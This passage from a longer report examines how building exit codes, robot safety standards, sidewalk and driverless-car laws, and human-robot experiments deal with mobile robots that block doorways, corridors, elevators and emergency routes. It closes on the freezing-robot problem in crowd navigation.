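| Two double doors of 64 inches, robot in the middle | 128 inches | 64 inches | 320 |

The last row leaves out the two 20-inch gaps beside the robot because each is narrower than even OSHA's minimum. The robot could combine them into one usable 40-inch gap by moving 20 inches sideways within the same doorway.

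If the robot blocks one of two single doors, people can still leave by the other, as the half-capacity rule intends. But the spare exit was there in case of fire, and with one door already blocked, nobody can leave if smoke reaches the other. Blocking one of two exits can therefore seem trivial day to day, because everyone uses the other door, even though it removes the spare exit that the design depends on.

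### Rules for things that move

The IBC already has a rule for one kind of moving obstacle, a door that opens into a corridor. The rule lets the door block more of the corridor briefly than indefinitely. iDigHardware's *Decoded* (2026) explains that the door may take up no more than half of the required width at any point in its swing, and no more than 7 inches once fully open.

A corridor that serves 300 people must be 60 inches wide, so a door may project up to 30 inches into it while swinging. The 24-inch robot would meet that limit while driving along the wall, leaving 36 inches for people. If it parked there, it would exceed the 7-inch limit by 17 inches. In a corridor of the minimum width, 44 inches, the robot would exceed the limit even while moving, because the limit would be 22 inches, and it would leave people only 20 inches.

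This is only an analogy, since the allowance applies to doors alone. The reasons it works for doors also may not hold for a robot. A hinge keeps the door in a known place, the widest part of the swing lasts about a second, and anybody can push the door out of the way. A robot can stop at the worst point and stay there. A similar rule for robots would have to limit how long the larger intrusion lasts, specify what happens when the robot breaks down, and include a clear way of measuring. Chicago's amendments to the IBC, in American Legal Publishing's *Means of egress sizing*, measure the width of a route at its narrowest point, which would prevent an operator from averaging a blocked spot with the open corridor on either side.

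OSHA has had to decide how to treat temporary obstacles at delivery companies, where packages constantly pass through the aisles. Under a 2009 settlement, OSHA agreed not to cite UPS for certain sorting slides that workers could easily detach or move. When the settlement ended, *Termination of the January 2009 Corporate-Wide Settlement Agreement between United Parcel Service* (Kapust, 2019) extended its approach to the whole courier industry. Inspectors would generally not cite a company for equipment placed temporarily in an exit route if it stood on one side, left at least one path, and could be moved immediately in an emergency. The path could even be narrower than 28 inches. The company also had to have and enforce written working methods.

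The memo allows no leniency directly outside or inside an exit door, or at either end of a stairway on the way to an exit, where even a small object can block the whole route. Violations continued despite the leniency allowed elsewhere. In December 2019, OSHA's *U.S. Department of Labor Cites UPS Inc. for Exposing Employees To Fire* (2019) reported obstructed exit routes and other hazards at a UPS facility in Massachusetts, with penalties totaling $431,517.

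Hospitals face the same problem with carts and beds, and many now use delivery robots too. The Joint Commission's *Means of Egress*, written for hospital staff, describes 8 feet as the best corridor width because two beds can pass each other. The 2012 edition of NFPA 101 allows certain wheeled equipment to stand in such corridors if at least 5 feet remain clear and the fire plan and staff training cover how to move it in an emergency. This applies to carts in use, emergency medical equipment, and equipment for lifting or transporting patients, so a robot parked between jobs would probably not qualify as a cart in use.

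Both exceptions depend on someone being able to move the object immediately. A nurse can push a cart aside without knowing anything about it, but a heavy robot with locked wheels may not move when pushed. OSHA requires exit doors to open from inside without "keys, tools, or special knowledge". The same standard for robots would require that a stranger be able to move one out of a doorway without an app, a password or a call to the operator.

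### The fires behind the rules

Many of these requirements address specific ways people have failed to get out. On March 25, 1911, a fire at the Triangle Shirtwaist factory in New York killed 146 workers. Flames cut off one of the two stairways from the ninth floor, the door to the other was locked, and the fire escape collapsed. At the owners' manslaughter trial, prosecutors produced the lock, recovered from the debris with its bolt extended. The jury acquitted the owners, largely because it wasn't convinced that they knew the door was locked at the time.

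New York then set up a commission to investigate factories, and the National Fire Protection Association formed a committee on safety to life in 1913. The committee studied deadly fires and in 1927 published the code that later became NFPA 101. An inspector today can act on a locked door before a fire happens, so the case doesn't have to depend on a lock recovered afterward.

The Cocoanut Grove nightclub in Boston burned on November 28, 1942, killing 492 people. The crowd jammed the revolving door at the main entrance, and staff had locked other exits. One door that did unlock opened inward, so the people pressing against it held it shut. The International Building Code (IBC) now requires a hinged door near every revolving door, and English law doesn't allow revolving doors as emergency exits. OSHA requires doors to open outward from rooms for more than 50 people. The revolving door worked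 until many people needed it at once, so watching it on a normal night would not have revealed the danger. Watching a robot yield to one pedestrian at a time could likewise fail to reveal that it would block a crowd.

The evidence is most detailed for the Station nightclub in Rhode Island, where stage fireworks ignited foam on the walls on February 20, 2003, and 100 people died. Grosshandler, Bryner and colleagues (2005), in a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reconstructed the evacuation using a video shot inside the club. Most of the crowd started to leave about 30 seconds after the fire began, and about two thirds of the occupants headed for the main entrance. Within 90 seconds, a crush in the entrance hallway had almost completely stopped the flow of people. When the investigators burned a replica of part of the club, conditions became deadly in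 about the same time.

A robot that needed a minute to notice an alarm, get instructions and drive away would have used up most of the time available there. The NIST team recommended that designers assume at least one exit, possibly the main entrance, will be unusable. It also recommended that the main entrance be able to handle two thirds of the occupants, and NFPA 101 later adopted that figure for new nightclubs. People tend to leave the way they came in, so a robot at the main entrance is likely to affect more people than one at an equally wide door at the back, although the half-capacity rule treats all exits as interchangeable.

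These histories show how exits failed, but we can't work out from them how many lives each rule has saved. Sprinklers, alarms and less flammable materials spread over the same decades, and fires that didn't become disasters because the exits were clear left much less evidence.

### When a building may keep people in

Codes sometimes allow a door to keep people inside briefly, under strict conditions. A delayed-exit lock, which shops use to prevent theft, keeps a door closed for a short time after someone pushes on it. Under the 2021 IBC, pushing for up to three seconds must start a countdown that nothing can cancel, and the door must unlock within 15 seconds, or 30 if officials approve. An alarm must sound at the door, and a sign must explain the delay. The building must have sprinklers or automatic fire detection, and the lock must release immediately if either system activates or the power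 fails. The code doesn't allow these locks in most assembly spaces, including the dining hall for 300 people.

Memory care units can use stricter locks because a resident with dementia may wander off and come to harm. The IBC allows this *controlled egress* in certain care facilities where residents' clinical needs require it. The door normally must unlock when fire systems activate or the power fails, and staff must be able to release it from a nursing station or similar place. Clinical staff must have the keys or codes, and the facility needs an approved unlocking procedure. The code waives some of these conditions, including automatic release, in psychiatric and cognitive treatment areas, but staff must still be able to open the doors. OSHA's rule permits locking exit doors from the inside only in mental, penal or correctional facilities, and then only with supervisors always on duty and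 an evacuation plan.

Locks can also protect people from danger outside the room. The 2027 IBC requires classroom doors to lock from the inside. Virginia's fire code permits extra devices that hold a door shut during an attack or an approved drill, but someone has to remove them immediately afterward.

A robot in a doorway meets almost none of these conditions. Nobody has assessed the people inside and found that they need to be kept in, no sign shows how long the robot will stay, and the robot may not be connected to the fire alarm. Unlike a magnetic lock, which releases when it loses power, a robot with a flat battery stays where it is. To match a delayed-exit lock, it would need wheels that release without power and a body light enough to push, or a rule that it keep clear of exits before its battery runs low.

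### Can an obstacle speed up an evacuation?

In the early 2000s, the physicist Dirk Helbing and colleagues, who built computer models of crowds in panic, proposed that a column placed in front of a door, slightly to one side, could help people get out faster. When everyone pushes toward a narrow opening, people can wedge against one another in an arch that blocks it. The column would take some of the pressure and reduce the number of people competing for the opening at once.

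An obstacle near an exit can improve the flow of some materials and animals. In *Silo Clogging Reduction by the Presence of an Obstacle*, Zuriguel and colleagues (2011) found that an obstacle above the outlet of a silo could make a flow of grains about a hundred times less likely to clog. Zuriguel and colleagues (2016) drove sheep through a narrow door with an obstacle placed at three distances from it. The flow improved at the two larger distances but got worse at the smallest, apparently because the sheep jammed between the obstacle and the door frame.

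Results with people are less favorable. Yanagisawa and colleagues (2009) reported a somewhat faster flow when an obstacle stood to one side of an exit's center line. But Garcimartín and colleagues (2018), in *Redefining the Role of Obstacles in Pedestrian Evacuation*, had volunteers leave a room with and without an obstacle and found that the obstacle didn't necessarily change the flow. They warned against applying results from animals to humans. The obstacle did reduce sudden sideways surges in a pushing crowd, which can make people fall, so it may improve safety even if it doesn't save time.

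The disagreement is hard to settle because researchers can't ethically expose volunteers to the pressure of a real emergency, which is when the proposed benefit should be greatest. The disputed benefit is also a weak reason to let robots stand near exits. The experiments use a fixed obstacle at a chosen distance in front of the door, and the sheep did worse when the obstacle was too close to the door. A robot in the doorway narrows the opening, while one in front of the door would have to hold the right position as a crowd pushed against it. If it tipped over, people could trip on it.

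### One option, protected for everyone

Building codes protect very few options, mainly the ability to get out of a building, but they do so for everyone inside whenever the building is in use. A blocked exit is a violation even if nobody wants to leave, which fits Berlin's view of freedom rather than Hobbes's. The codes also avoid a weakness of empowerment, which barely falls when a robot closes the only exit from a large hall. Under the codes, a designer can't compensate for a missing exit by adding places to sit, or for trapping one group by shortening the average journey.

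Building codes also avoid the problem that made impact penalties useless against a parked robot, because an inspector compares the exit with the width the code requires rather than with what would happen if the robot did nothing. A robot that narrows the exit below that width is in violation as long as it stays there, even if someone switched it on in the doorway. Checking for a violation requires a tape measure, or a map of the exits and the robot's position, but no knowledge of what anyone wants. The drawback is that people had to decide in advance, room by room, which routes matter, and impact penalties were meant to spare designers from making such lists.

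That list leaves out most of what people do in buildings. The Oregon code doesn't count elevators toward the required means of egress, except for certain elevators that serve as accessible exits, so a robot that fills an elevator on an ordinary day generally breaks no exit rule. The required route ends at the public way, so it doesn't include most of the sidewalks where delivery robots operate. Codes also cover getting out much more than getting in. The cleaning robot that stopped in front of the airport toilet obstructed people on both sides of the door, but exit rules protect only those trying to leave.

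## Laws and standards for robots in shared space

Exit rules protect the route out of a building from any kind of obstruction. Rules written for robots mostly regulate the machine, to stop it from hitting people. Only a few deal with obstruction. Some of these set a minimum width, while others require a machine to yield, stay away from certain places or leave when told to.

### Service robots

The main international standard for robots that work among the public is ISO 13482, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The first edition, *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), mainly covers hazards to people, along with pets and property where appropriate. A second edition has been in preparation for several years. ISO registered the final draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, for formal approval in July 2025, according to its catalogue entry. *Service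 Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, from the testing company Intertek, already refers to an updated "EN ISO 13482:2026" and names UL 3300 as a North American requirement.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), in the draft its members voted on, limits its scope "primarily to human safety". Its headings list batteries, sharp shapes, noise, mental stress, instability, collisions and wrong decisions by the robot, but not obstruction. The word does appear in the definition of a "hazardous obstacle", an object or obstruction that could cause harm if the robot collided with it, but there it means something in the robot's way.

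Two clauses come closer to the problem. One is titled "Moving robot in emergency situations", and the other, new in this edition, covers robots that use elevators. People need to be able to move a robot to clear it from an exit, but being able to move it is different from a duty to keep the exit clear.

The draft also leaves out several kinds of machine, including medical robots, driverless industrial trucks and the cleaning robots that other standards cover. It therefore probably would not apply to the robot that stopped outside the airport toilet.

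Stopping is one of the standard's protective measures. BSI's *A guide to the British Standard for personal care robots*, written for consumers about the 2014 edition, explains that robots can stop safely when they sense an obstacle. It also says that a robot carrying a person should stop where the passenger can get off safely. This example covers only the passenger, who is the robot's user, although bystanders have the same interest in where the robot stops. The 2024 draft removes the clauses on robots that carry people.

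Robots that have to balance, including humanoids, need separate rules because they can fall over without power. BSI lists a planned standard for two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing robots, but it covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. If a wheeled robot with a flat battery blocked a doorway, someone could release its wheels and push it away, but they might have to drag a humanoid.

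### Driverless trucks in factories and warehouses

ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, from small carts to automated forklifts. The final draft of the current edition, *Industrial trucks — Safety requirements and verification — Part 4* (2023), excludes trucks meant for public zones, which it defines as spaces open to people without special training. It defines an escape route as "space provided for a person to exit away from the hazard(s)", whereas a means of egress must lead to a public way outside. A worker could therefore have enough space to get away from a moving truck and still be unable to leave the building.

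The most concrete protection is a minimum clearance around the truck. ISO 3691-4:2020 requires more than 500 mm on both sides of a truck and ahead of it for the truck to travel at its rated speed in an ordinary operating zone, according to an extract in TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021). When a person enters the aisle, the truck must stop if it can't pass with 500 mm to spare, or else pass between 100 and 500 mm from the wall, according to *Safety on Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), a guide by the safety equipment maker Pilz. If it passes that close to the wall, the wall side becomes an "operating hazard zone", where the truck needs extra warnings and can't exceed 1.2 meters per second.

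A clearance that protects people from a moving truck can leave them with a poor route past a stopped one. Suppose a truck 600 mm wide drives down an aisle about 1,600 mm wide. Driving in the middle is safer while the truck is moving because it leaves about 500 mm (20 inches) on each side. But if the truck breaks down there, both gaps are narrower than OSHA's 28-inch minimum. If it had first moved to within 100 mm of one wall, it would have left about 900 mm (35 inches) on the other side.

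Pilz also lists places that need attention when a company installs trucks, including emergency exits, where trucks should avoid stopping. The installer can mark these exits on the truck's map. But the guide includes this item as part of assessing a particular site, so its effect depends on whether the assessor thinks of every exit.

German guidance is more explicit about obstruction. *Automated driving vehicles on company premises* (2026), published by DGUV, the umbrella body for Germany's statutory accident insurers, defines a safe condition as one in which the vehicle has stopped all dangerous movements and "obstruction of persons and other traffic objects is avoided as far as possible". Under this definition, a vehicle that stops across a walkway when it could have reached a lay-by is not in a fully safe condition. The guidance allows vehicles to leave their lanes to reach a lay-by.

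It also includes a rule that, on premises only authorized people can enter, vehicles may drive only if "adequate traffic space is available without obstructing other road users". DGUV makes the rule mandatory for vehicles that use several defined lanes, share a corridor with oncoming traffic or move freely. For vehicles in a single defined lane or a one-way corridor, it is optional or depends on the system. The rule applies to driving, so a parked vehicle falls only under the definition of a safe condition. "As far as possible" leaves a lot of room for judgment. A truck with a failed motor can't move, but an operator might also argue that moving a working truck would have taken too long.

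### What indoor robots do when an alarm sounds

During a fire, a robot must not block people or hold open the doors that keep smoke from spreading. The German door manufacturer Hörmann describes a controller that handles the second problem. When a fire alarm goes off, the controller communicates directly with the driverless vehicles. Depending on where a vehicle is, it either finishes driving through the door or stops outside the door's safety area. A backup battery keeps the controller working in a power cut.

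This is close to what a person in the building would want, because the vehicle never stops in the doorway. But the rule is meant to let the door close, so a vehicle could still wait just outside the safety area, in the corridor that leads to the door. A rule designed for evacuation would also have to specify where the vehicle waits and how much of the corridor it leaves free.

California's Department of Health Care Access and Information, which regulates hospital buildings, sets conditions for automated vehicles that carry supplies. It requires smoke detection throughout the corridors the vehicles use and in the room where they charge. A hospital should show that its vehicles won't open the charging room's door if there is smoke inside. Smoke detection also switches off powered door openers, and a hospital needs approval for any opener that must keep working during an alarm to let vehicles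 through.

These conditions limit the spread of smoke, but they could also strand a robot. If a robot relies on a powered door to get back to its charging room, that door may no longer open once the alarm starts. The hospital has to either keep the door opener running during an alarm or give the robot a place to wait on every stretch of corridor.

A robot must detect a fire alarm before it can respond. Aethon, which makes the TUG hospital delivery robot, advertises that its robots can connect to doors, elevators and fire alarms. *Fahrerlose Transportsysteme und mobile Roboter* (2023), a leaflet by the Austrian accident insurer AUVA, explains that a central computer in industrial systems can track every vehicle and coordinate them with fire doors and elevators. In Lafayette College's *Application Risk Assessment*, a student team planned for its delivery robot to listen for the alarm through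 a microphone, because the robot "should never be an obstacle in the event of an emergency". A microphone needs no connection to the building, but it may miss a distant alarm or react to a similar sound.

Hospitals may ask people to make way for robots. UNC Health Care's *The TUG robots are coming* (2018) told staff and visitors to step aside if a TUG came toward them and to move anything in its path "to keep delivery times low". The robots mostly used back hallways, so few visitors would have met one. Still, the instruction gives the robot priority over bystanders, while laws for sidewalk robots require the opposite.

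### Delivery robots on sidewalks

Virginia passed the first US state law on sidewalk delivery robots in 2017, and many other states have since passed similar ones. The laws usually call the robots "personal delivery devices". Florida's statute, which is typical, gives a robot the rights and duties of a pedestrian, except that the robot must yield the right-of-way to pedestrians and "must not unreasonably interfere with pedestrians or traffic". The robot must also have brakes and a plate with the operator's contact details, and the operator must control or monitor it while it is on the sidewalk. Texas imposes similar duties and also prohibits the robots from unreasonably obstructing other traffic, including pedestrians.

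The duty to yield does little to prevent obstruction. It determines who goes first when a robot and a person want the same space. A robot can satisfy it by stopping, even if it stops in the middle of a narrow sidewalk and leaves people no room to pass.

The ban on unreasonable interference covers that case, but Florida's law doesn't specify how narrow a gap or how long a stop is unreasonable. A court could consider that a wheelchair user had no other route, or that the robot had broken down a minute earlier. That flexibility is useful after an incident, but it gives the robot's designer little help in deciding whether the robot may wait for 20 seconds at the top of a curb ramp.

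Cities can also require permits and cap the number of robots. San Francisco's 2017 ordinance, one of the strictest, allowed each company to test at most three robots, with no more than nine citywide, and restricted them to a few industrial areas. A cap limits the likely number of obstructions but doesn't make each one less serious. It also doesn't specify where a robot should wait, though keeping robots off busy sidewalks reduces the number of people they can affect.

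### Clear widths for wheelchair users

Accessibility rules are more precise about space. The standards under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) require accessible routes to have a clear width of at least 36 inches, which may narrow to 32 inches for a stretch of up to 24 inches, such as at a doorway. For sidewalks, the US Access Board's 2023 guidelines call for a continuous clear width of 48 inches. These guidelines become enforceable only when another federal agency adopts them as a standard.

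Both are rules for designing and building routes, but we can use them to work out how much space a robot leaves. In the table, the robot is 24 inches wide and parks against one edge.

| Sidewalk width | Width left beside the robot | Meets 36 inches | Meets 48 inches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 inches | 24 inches | No | No |
| 60 inches | 36 inches | Yes | No |
| 72 inches | 48 inches | Yes | Yes |

A sidewalk built to the 48-inch minimum therefore has no room for a parked robot. A robot that stops in the middle of the 72-inch sidewalk leaves 24 inches on each side and fails both tests. A robot parked on a curb ramp may fail even when the sidewalk is wide, because a wheelchair user can't use the extra sidewalk to get over the curb.

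The ADA also requires cities and businesses to keep accessible features in working order. The regulations allow "isolated or temporary interruptions in service or access due to maintenance or repairs". A robot making a delivery isn't doing maintenance or repairs, so this exception doesn't clearly cover it. But under the Justice Department's technical manual for state and local governments, an isolated instance of an object on an accessible route is not a violation if someone promptly removes it.

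A single brief stop would therefore probably not break the rule, but repeated stops by robots on the same ramp might. The duty to keep the route accessible usually falls on the city or a business. A robot's operator may have no such duty for a public sidewalk, even though only the operator can move the robot remotely. The allowance is also more lenient than OSHA's rule for exits, which prohibits even temporary obstructions.

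### Driverless cars and emergency scenes

Fire engines need much more room. The International Fire Code requires their access roads to have at least 20 feet of unobstructed width and prohibits parking that obstructs them. A 7-foot-wide car stopped at one edge of a 20-foot road would leave 13 feet. An engine might get through, but crews also need room to open its doors and pull out hoses, and the road would no longer meet the code.

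Ordinary traffic law covers some obstructions. When an emergency vehicle approaches with its lights and siren on, California requires drivers to pull over to the right, clear of any intersection, and stop. It also bans stopping within 15 feet of the driveway entrance to a fire station, except when necessary to avoid a conflict with other traffic or to follow an officer or a traffic signal. Both rules govern where a vehicle stops as well as when, so a vehicle can't satisfy them just by braking.

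A driverless car that can't continue its trip enters a *minimal risk condition*, a stable state that is usually a stop. California's 2018 regulations described this as a reasonably safe state, such as a complete stop, after the automated system fails. That description has no clause about avoiding obstruction, unlike the German definition for company premises. A car stopped in front of a fire station could be in a minimal risk condition because it is unlikely to hit anyone, even though it delays help for someone several streets away.

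In 2024, California passed Assembly Bill 1777, which added a duty to leave an area when emergency officials request it. Officials can send a company an electronic message marking an area on a map, and the company must direct its vehicles to leave or avoid that area within two minutes of receiving the message. The law also requires a two-way voice link so that responders near a car can talk to a remote human operator. These duties took effect in July 2026.

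The two-minute limit runs from when the message arrives. Officials must first notice the problem, set the boundaries and send them, so vehicles may be in the way for much longer. The wording also leaves some doubt about whether every vehicle must be outside the area within two minutes or the company only has to send the order by then. Even two minutes can be too long in a building fire. In the Station nightclub fire, the main entrance jammed in less time.

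A police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can issue the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" instead of an ordinary ticket, and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then reviews the notice. Under its 2026 regulations, the DMV can suspend a company's permit or restrict its fleet size, operating area or speeds. For a large company, a smaller permitted fleet could matter far more than a fine, but these penalties come after the event and don't move a car that is in the way. The regulations also require companies to answer calls from emergency responders within 30 seconds.

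Texas has relied more on preparation. A 2025 law requires companies to give emergency responders a plan for dealing with their driverless vehicles before the state authorizes them to operate. A plan can help firefighters move a car that can't drive, which an electronic order to leave can't do. But the requirement doesn't set a deadline for clearing the road.

### Which duties a machine could check

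These duties differ in how much a machine would have to know in order to comply.

| Form of duty | Example | What the machine needs | Could it check for itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed width | 48 inches on a sidewalk, 20 feet for a fire road | Its own size and position, and the edges of the route | Mostly |
| Forbidden place | An emergency exit, a fire station driveway | An accurate map and its position | Mostly |
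| Duty to yield | Pedestrians on a sidewalk | Detection of people and a prediction of where they are going | Partly |
| No unreasonable interference | Florida's sidewalk law | A judgment about delay, other routes and who is affected | No |
| Leave on command | California's emergency messages | A working connection and a route out | Yes, after the command arrives |
| Time limit | Two minutes to direct vehicles away | A clock and a defined starting point | Yes |
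| Avoid obstruction as far as possible | Germany's definition of a safe condition | A comparison of all the places it could reach | Partly |

Rules that set a fixed width are the easiest to apply before anyone is inconvenienced, because a robot with a laser scanner can measure the gap beside it. The robot also needs a map of the usable route, since it might otherwise count a flower bed or a steep slope as part of the gap.

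A duty to leave on command requires less understanding from the robot, because a person has already decided that the area must be clear. It therefore protects only people whose needs reach someone with the power to send the command. A wheelchair user stuck behind a delivery robot, for example, can't send an emergency message to its operator's fleet.

Regulators could make "unreasonable interference" easier to check by setting a minimum clear width and a time limit. A city might require any robot that stops for more than ten seconds to leave 48 inches clear, and ban robots from stopping on curb ramps except to avoid a collision. A robot could check each part of that rule before choosing where to wait. A robot that breaks down might still violate the rule, so the city would also need to set a deadline for the operator to remove it and ensure that people nearby have a way to move it sooner.

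## Experiments with people: doorways, elevators, corridors and crowds

A duty to yield works only if the robot's rule for who goes first matches people's expectations. In experiments it often doesn't, partly because many people think a robot should never have priority over them. Researchers have mostly measured how these conflicts affect the robot's journey or people's opinion of the robot, so we often have to infer what bystanders lost.

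### Who goes first through a doorway

*Autonomy, Social Agency, and the Integration of Human and Robot Environments* (Thomas, 2019) reports two doorway studies, the first of which Thomas and Richard Vaughan had published in 2018. In each trial, a participant carried a form through a doorway to a box in the next room while a robot about as high as a table came the other way, and then both went back. Each study had 20 participants, who each made five round trips and met the robot once in each direction, giving 200 encounters per study. Whoever started nearer the door had the right of way, which was the person on the way out and the robot on the way back.

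In the first study, when the robot met someone at the door, it stopped and backed up slightly. It then waited 2 seconds before moving forward if it was its turn and 8 seconds if it wasn't. Nearly all participants went first when it was their turn. When it was the robot's turn, they gave way in only about half of the encounters in which they were free to choose. Before the last round, the researcher explained how the robot worked. Four people then started giving way, but five others stopped doing so.

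In the second study, the robot estimated whether it or the person would reach the door first. If the person would, the robot pulled aside early. Otherwise, it sped up.

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's behavior | Stops and waits | Pulls aside early or speeds up |
| People gave way when it was the robot's turn | 51% | 65% |
| Average time if the person gave way | 14.3 seconds | 12.8 seconds |
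| Average time if the person didn't | 19.6 seconds | 18.7 seconds |

The increase from 51% to 65% could be due to chance. The differences in time are statistically significant, but each time was measured until both the person and the robot had arrived. As Thomas acknowledges, someone who went out of turn may have arrived sooner while the robot did all the waiting. A measure of obstruction would count only the time that the person lost.

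The second robot also divided opinion more. Some of the most negative comments came from people who had given way because they felt the robot forced them to. Three participants thought a robot should never have the right of way, compared with one in the first study. Thomas calls this reaction "agency alienation". A high rate of giving way therefore isn't evidence that a robot obstructs people less, because some people give way when they feel they have no choice.

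A robot can also learn the habits of a particular person. In *AToM* (2025), ten people each walked through a doorway 20 times while a robot tried to pass. One person went first in every round after the fifth. Another went first for several rounds, then began giving way after the fifteenth. The robot moved more efficiently once a person's behavior became consistent, and nobody collided with it. This could work well for a cleaning robot and the staff who see it every day, but not for a traveler who meets the robot once, because it has no earlier encounters with that person to learn from.

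When a robot yields, it has to make that clear. *Mobile Robot Yielding Cues for Human-Robot Spatial Interaction* tested several signals at a doorway or similar bottleneck by showing videos to 102 people online, and backing away was the most socially acceptable. Backing away also frees some of the space, whereas a robot that stops and flashes a light may be signaling people to go ahead while still filling the doorway.

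### Competing for an elevator

Babel, Welsch and colleagues (2024), in *A Robot Jumping the Queue*, asked 335 people online to imagine coming home in a hurry with heavy shopping. The building's one small elevator could fit either them or a humanoid delivery robot, but not both. Some participants first read that the robot would give priority to humans. Others read that it would not always do so. All of them then chose who should go first, once when the robot said nothing and once after it either asked politely or gave a command ("Let me go first!"). Anyone who let the robot go first had to wait 30 seconds in front of the screen.

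| Participants expected the robot to | Type of request | What the robot then did | Let it go first without a request | Let it go first after the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Polite | Waited | 38% | 68% |
| Wait | Polite | Went first | 34% | 62% |
| Wait | Command | Waited | 34% | 50% |
| Wait | Command | Went first | 34% | 56% |
| Go first | Polite | Went first | 48% | 83% |
| Go first | Command | Went first | 40% | 65% |

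Participants liked the robot less if it gave a command, but whether it commanded or asked politely made no statistically significant difference to their choices. They were also more generous toward people than toward the robot. In the group in the first row, 86% said they would let a human courier go first in the same situation, compared with 68% for the robot.

Some participants decided to go first, expecting the robot to wait, but it took the elevator anyway. They rated the robot as much less acceptable than people who had agreed to let it go did, even though both groups had lost the same ride. After a polite request, the average scores were −1.20 and 0.42, respectively. The ratings fit Hobbes's view that a closed door matters only to someone who wants to go through it. A satisfaction survey would miss most of the options that a robot takes from people who weren't about to use them.

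Babel and colleagues suggest that service robots would be more effective if people stopped expecting them to be submissive. But this would make people more willing to give up the elevator without making the robot take it less often. It would also affect some people more than others, since someone who can't climb the stairs has no other way up. The researchers warn about older people who need the elevator and people who can't stand for long, and suggest that everyone should be free to refuse the robot's request.

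This study is one of several about how a robot can get people to move. *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots*, for example, compares strategies a robot could use when a person is in its way, with silent waiting as the baseline. Experiments on how a person can get a robot to move seem much rarer, although a person stuck behind a robot faces that problem.

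### Corridors in hospitals and public places

The same robot can inconvenience people much more in one corridor than in another. Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008), in *Robots in organizations*, observed and interviewed hospital staff who worked around Aethon's TUG delivery robot. Staff on the post-partum units, which care for mothers after birth, made the robot part of their routine. On the medical units, it disrupted people's work and many staff resisted it. Corridors there were busy and cluttered, so the robot often got stuck, and staff had little tolerance for interruptions.

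*How do people react to a robot colleague?* quotes a worker on the post-natal ward who called the robot "my buddy", while people on the cancer ward found it extremely annoying. Boinot, in *A robot as a co-worker?*, attributes the difference partly to the work. Post-natal staff faced fewer critical situations and had less need to multitask, and a maintenance worker was always there to load the robot.

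The study's evidence is qualitative, so we can't tell from it how often the robot blocked anyone or for how long. It suggests that a single limit on stopping time for a whole hospital would be a mistake, because a ten-second stop may be harmless outside a linen room but dangerous on a ward where staff may have to rush to a patient.

Robots also have trouble in corridors because of their shape. *Would You Mind Me if I Pass by You?* (2022) examined 54 crossings in the narrow aisles of a mock store, where one person played a clerk and the other a customer. The clerks turned their bodies every time, and the customers did so in all but six crossings. People take up much less width when they turn sideways. A round robot can't narrow itself this way, so in a narrow aisle the person has to make most of the room unless the robot backs out.

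People adjust to robots in wide spaces too. In *Assessing Pedestrian Behavior Around Autonomous Cleaning Robots in Public Spaces*, Raab, Miller and colleagues (2025) observed pedestrians who encountered working cleaning robots they had not been told about. How people moved depended on the robot's size and movement pattern. An operator could therefore inconvenience pedestrians less by choosing a smaller machine or a different cleaning route, without improving the robot's ability to recognize people.

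### Why a cautious robot can freeze

The main practical objection to protecting everyone's space is that it might leave a robot unable to move. In 2010, Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause called this the *freezing robot problem*. It occurs when a robot treats people as moving obstacles that won't react to it.

Suppose a robot is driving down a hall 6 meters wide. Three people are walking toward it side by side, at 1, 3 and 5 meters from the left wall. The robot plans its path as follows:

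1. It predicts where each person will walk, on the assumption that nobody will make room for it.
2. It rules out any position within 0.5 meters of a predicted path.
3. It widens this margin by 0.25 meters for each second it looks ahead, because people may change direction.
4. It searches for a path that stays outside every margin.

One second ahead, the robot rules out a strip 1.5 meters wide for each person, which leaves gaps between the strips. Two seconds ahead, the strips are 2 meters wide and cover the whole hall. If the people are more than two seconds away, the robot finds no safe path and stops, even though it could easily fit between them.

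Better predictions would solve this case, since the strips would stay 1 meter wide if the robot knew exactly where everyone was going. But *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that a robot can freeze even with perfect predictions. If six people walk side by side, one in each meter of the hall, even 1-meter strips fill it. A human walking toward them would probably get through, because two of them would move apart.

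Freezing doesn't protect people's options either, because the robot may stop in the middle of the crowd.

### Predicting how people and robots will make room

Trautman and Krause's solution was to predict the robot's path and everyone else's together. *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017) describes this as a joint decision. The robot looks for the most likely combination of paths and then takes the first step of its own. The probability of a combination is proportional to

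ψ × p(robot's path) × p(first person's path) × p(second person's path) × …

Each p is the probability of that path considered alone, given how the robot or person has moved so far. The factor ψ (psi) is close to 1 when everyone keeps their distance and close to 0 when any two would collide. A path through the group is now possible, because the most likely combination may include two people stepping aside.

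The formula also determines how far each party steps aside. In a simplified case, a robot and a person need another 50 cm between them, and each has a preferred line with a bell-shaped spread of likely paths around it. If the spreads are equal, the likeliest outcome is that each moves 25 cm. If the person's spread is twice as wide as the robot's, the person moves 40 cm and the robot only 10 cm, because each one's share is proportional to the square of its spread. A designer could therefore make the robot yield more by widening the spread of its path. A model that used the same spread for every person would predict that someone pushing a stretcher will step aside as readily as someone walking alone.

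*Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2017) learns the joint prediction from recordings of pedestrians, so that the robot moves more like a person. The robot would presumably learn how people usually share the effort among themselves, but the doorway studies suggest that many people are less willing to make room for a robot.

Trautman and colleagues tested joint prediction in a crowded university cafeteria. The review *Evaluation of Socially-Aware Robot Navigation* lists it as an example of a field study, with 488 runs over three months. At crowd densities near 0.8 people per square meter, the robot did about as well with their best method as under human remote control. A planner that didn't model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A simpler planner that only reacted to nearby obstacles was inadequate above 0.55 people per square meter.

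These results show that a robot can move through a fairly dense crowd without freezing. But the main measures were the robot's safety and efficiency, so they don't show how far out of their way the diners had to walk. A robot could do well on both because people kept making room for it.

### Other ways to avoid freezing

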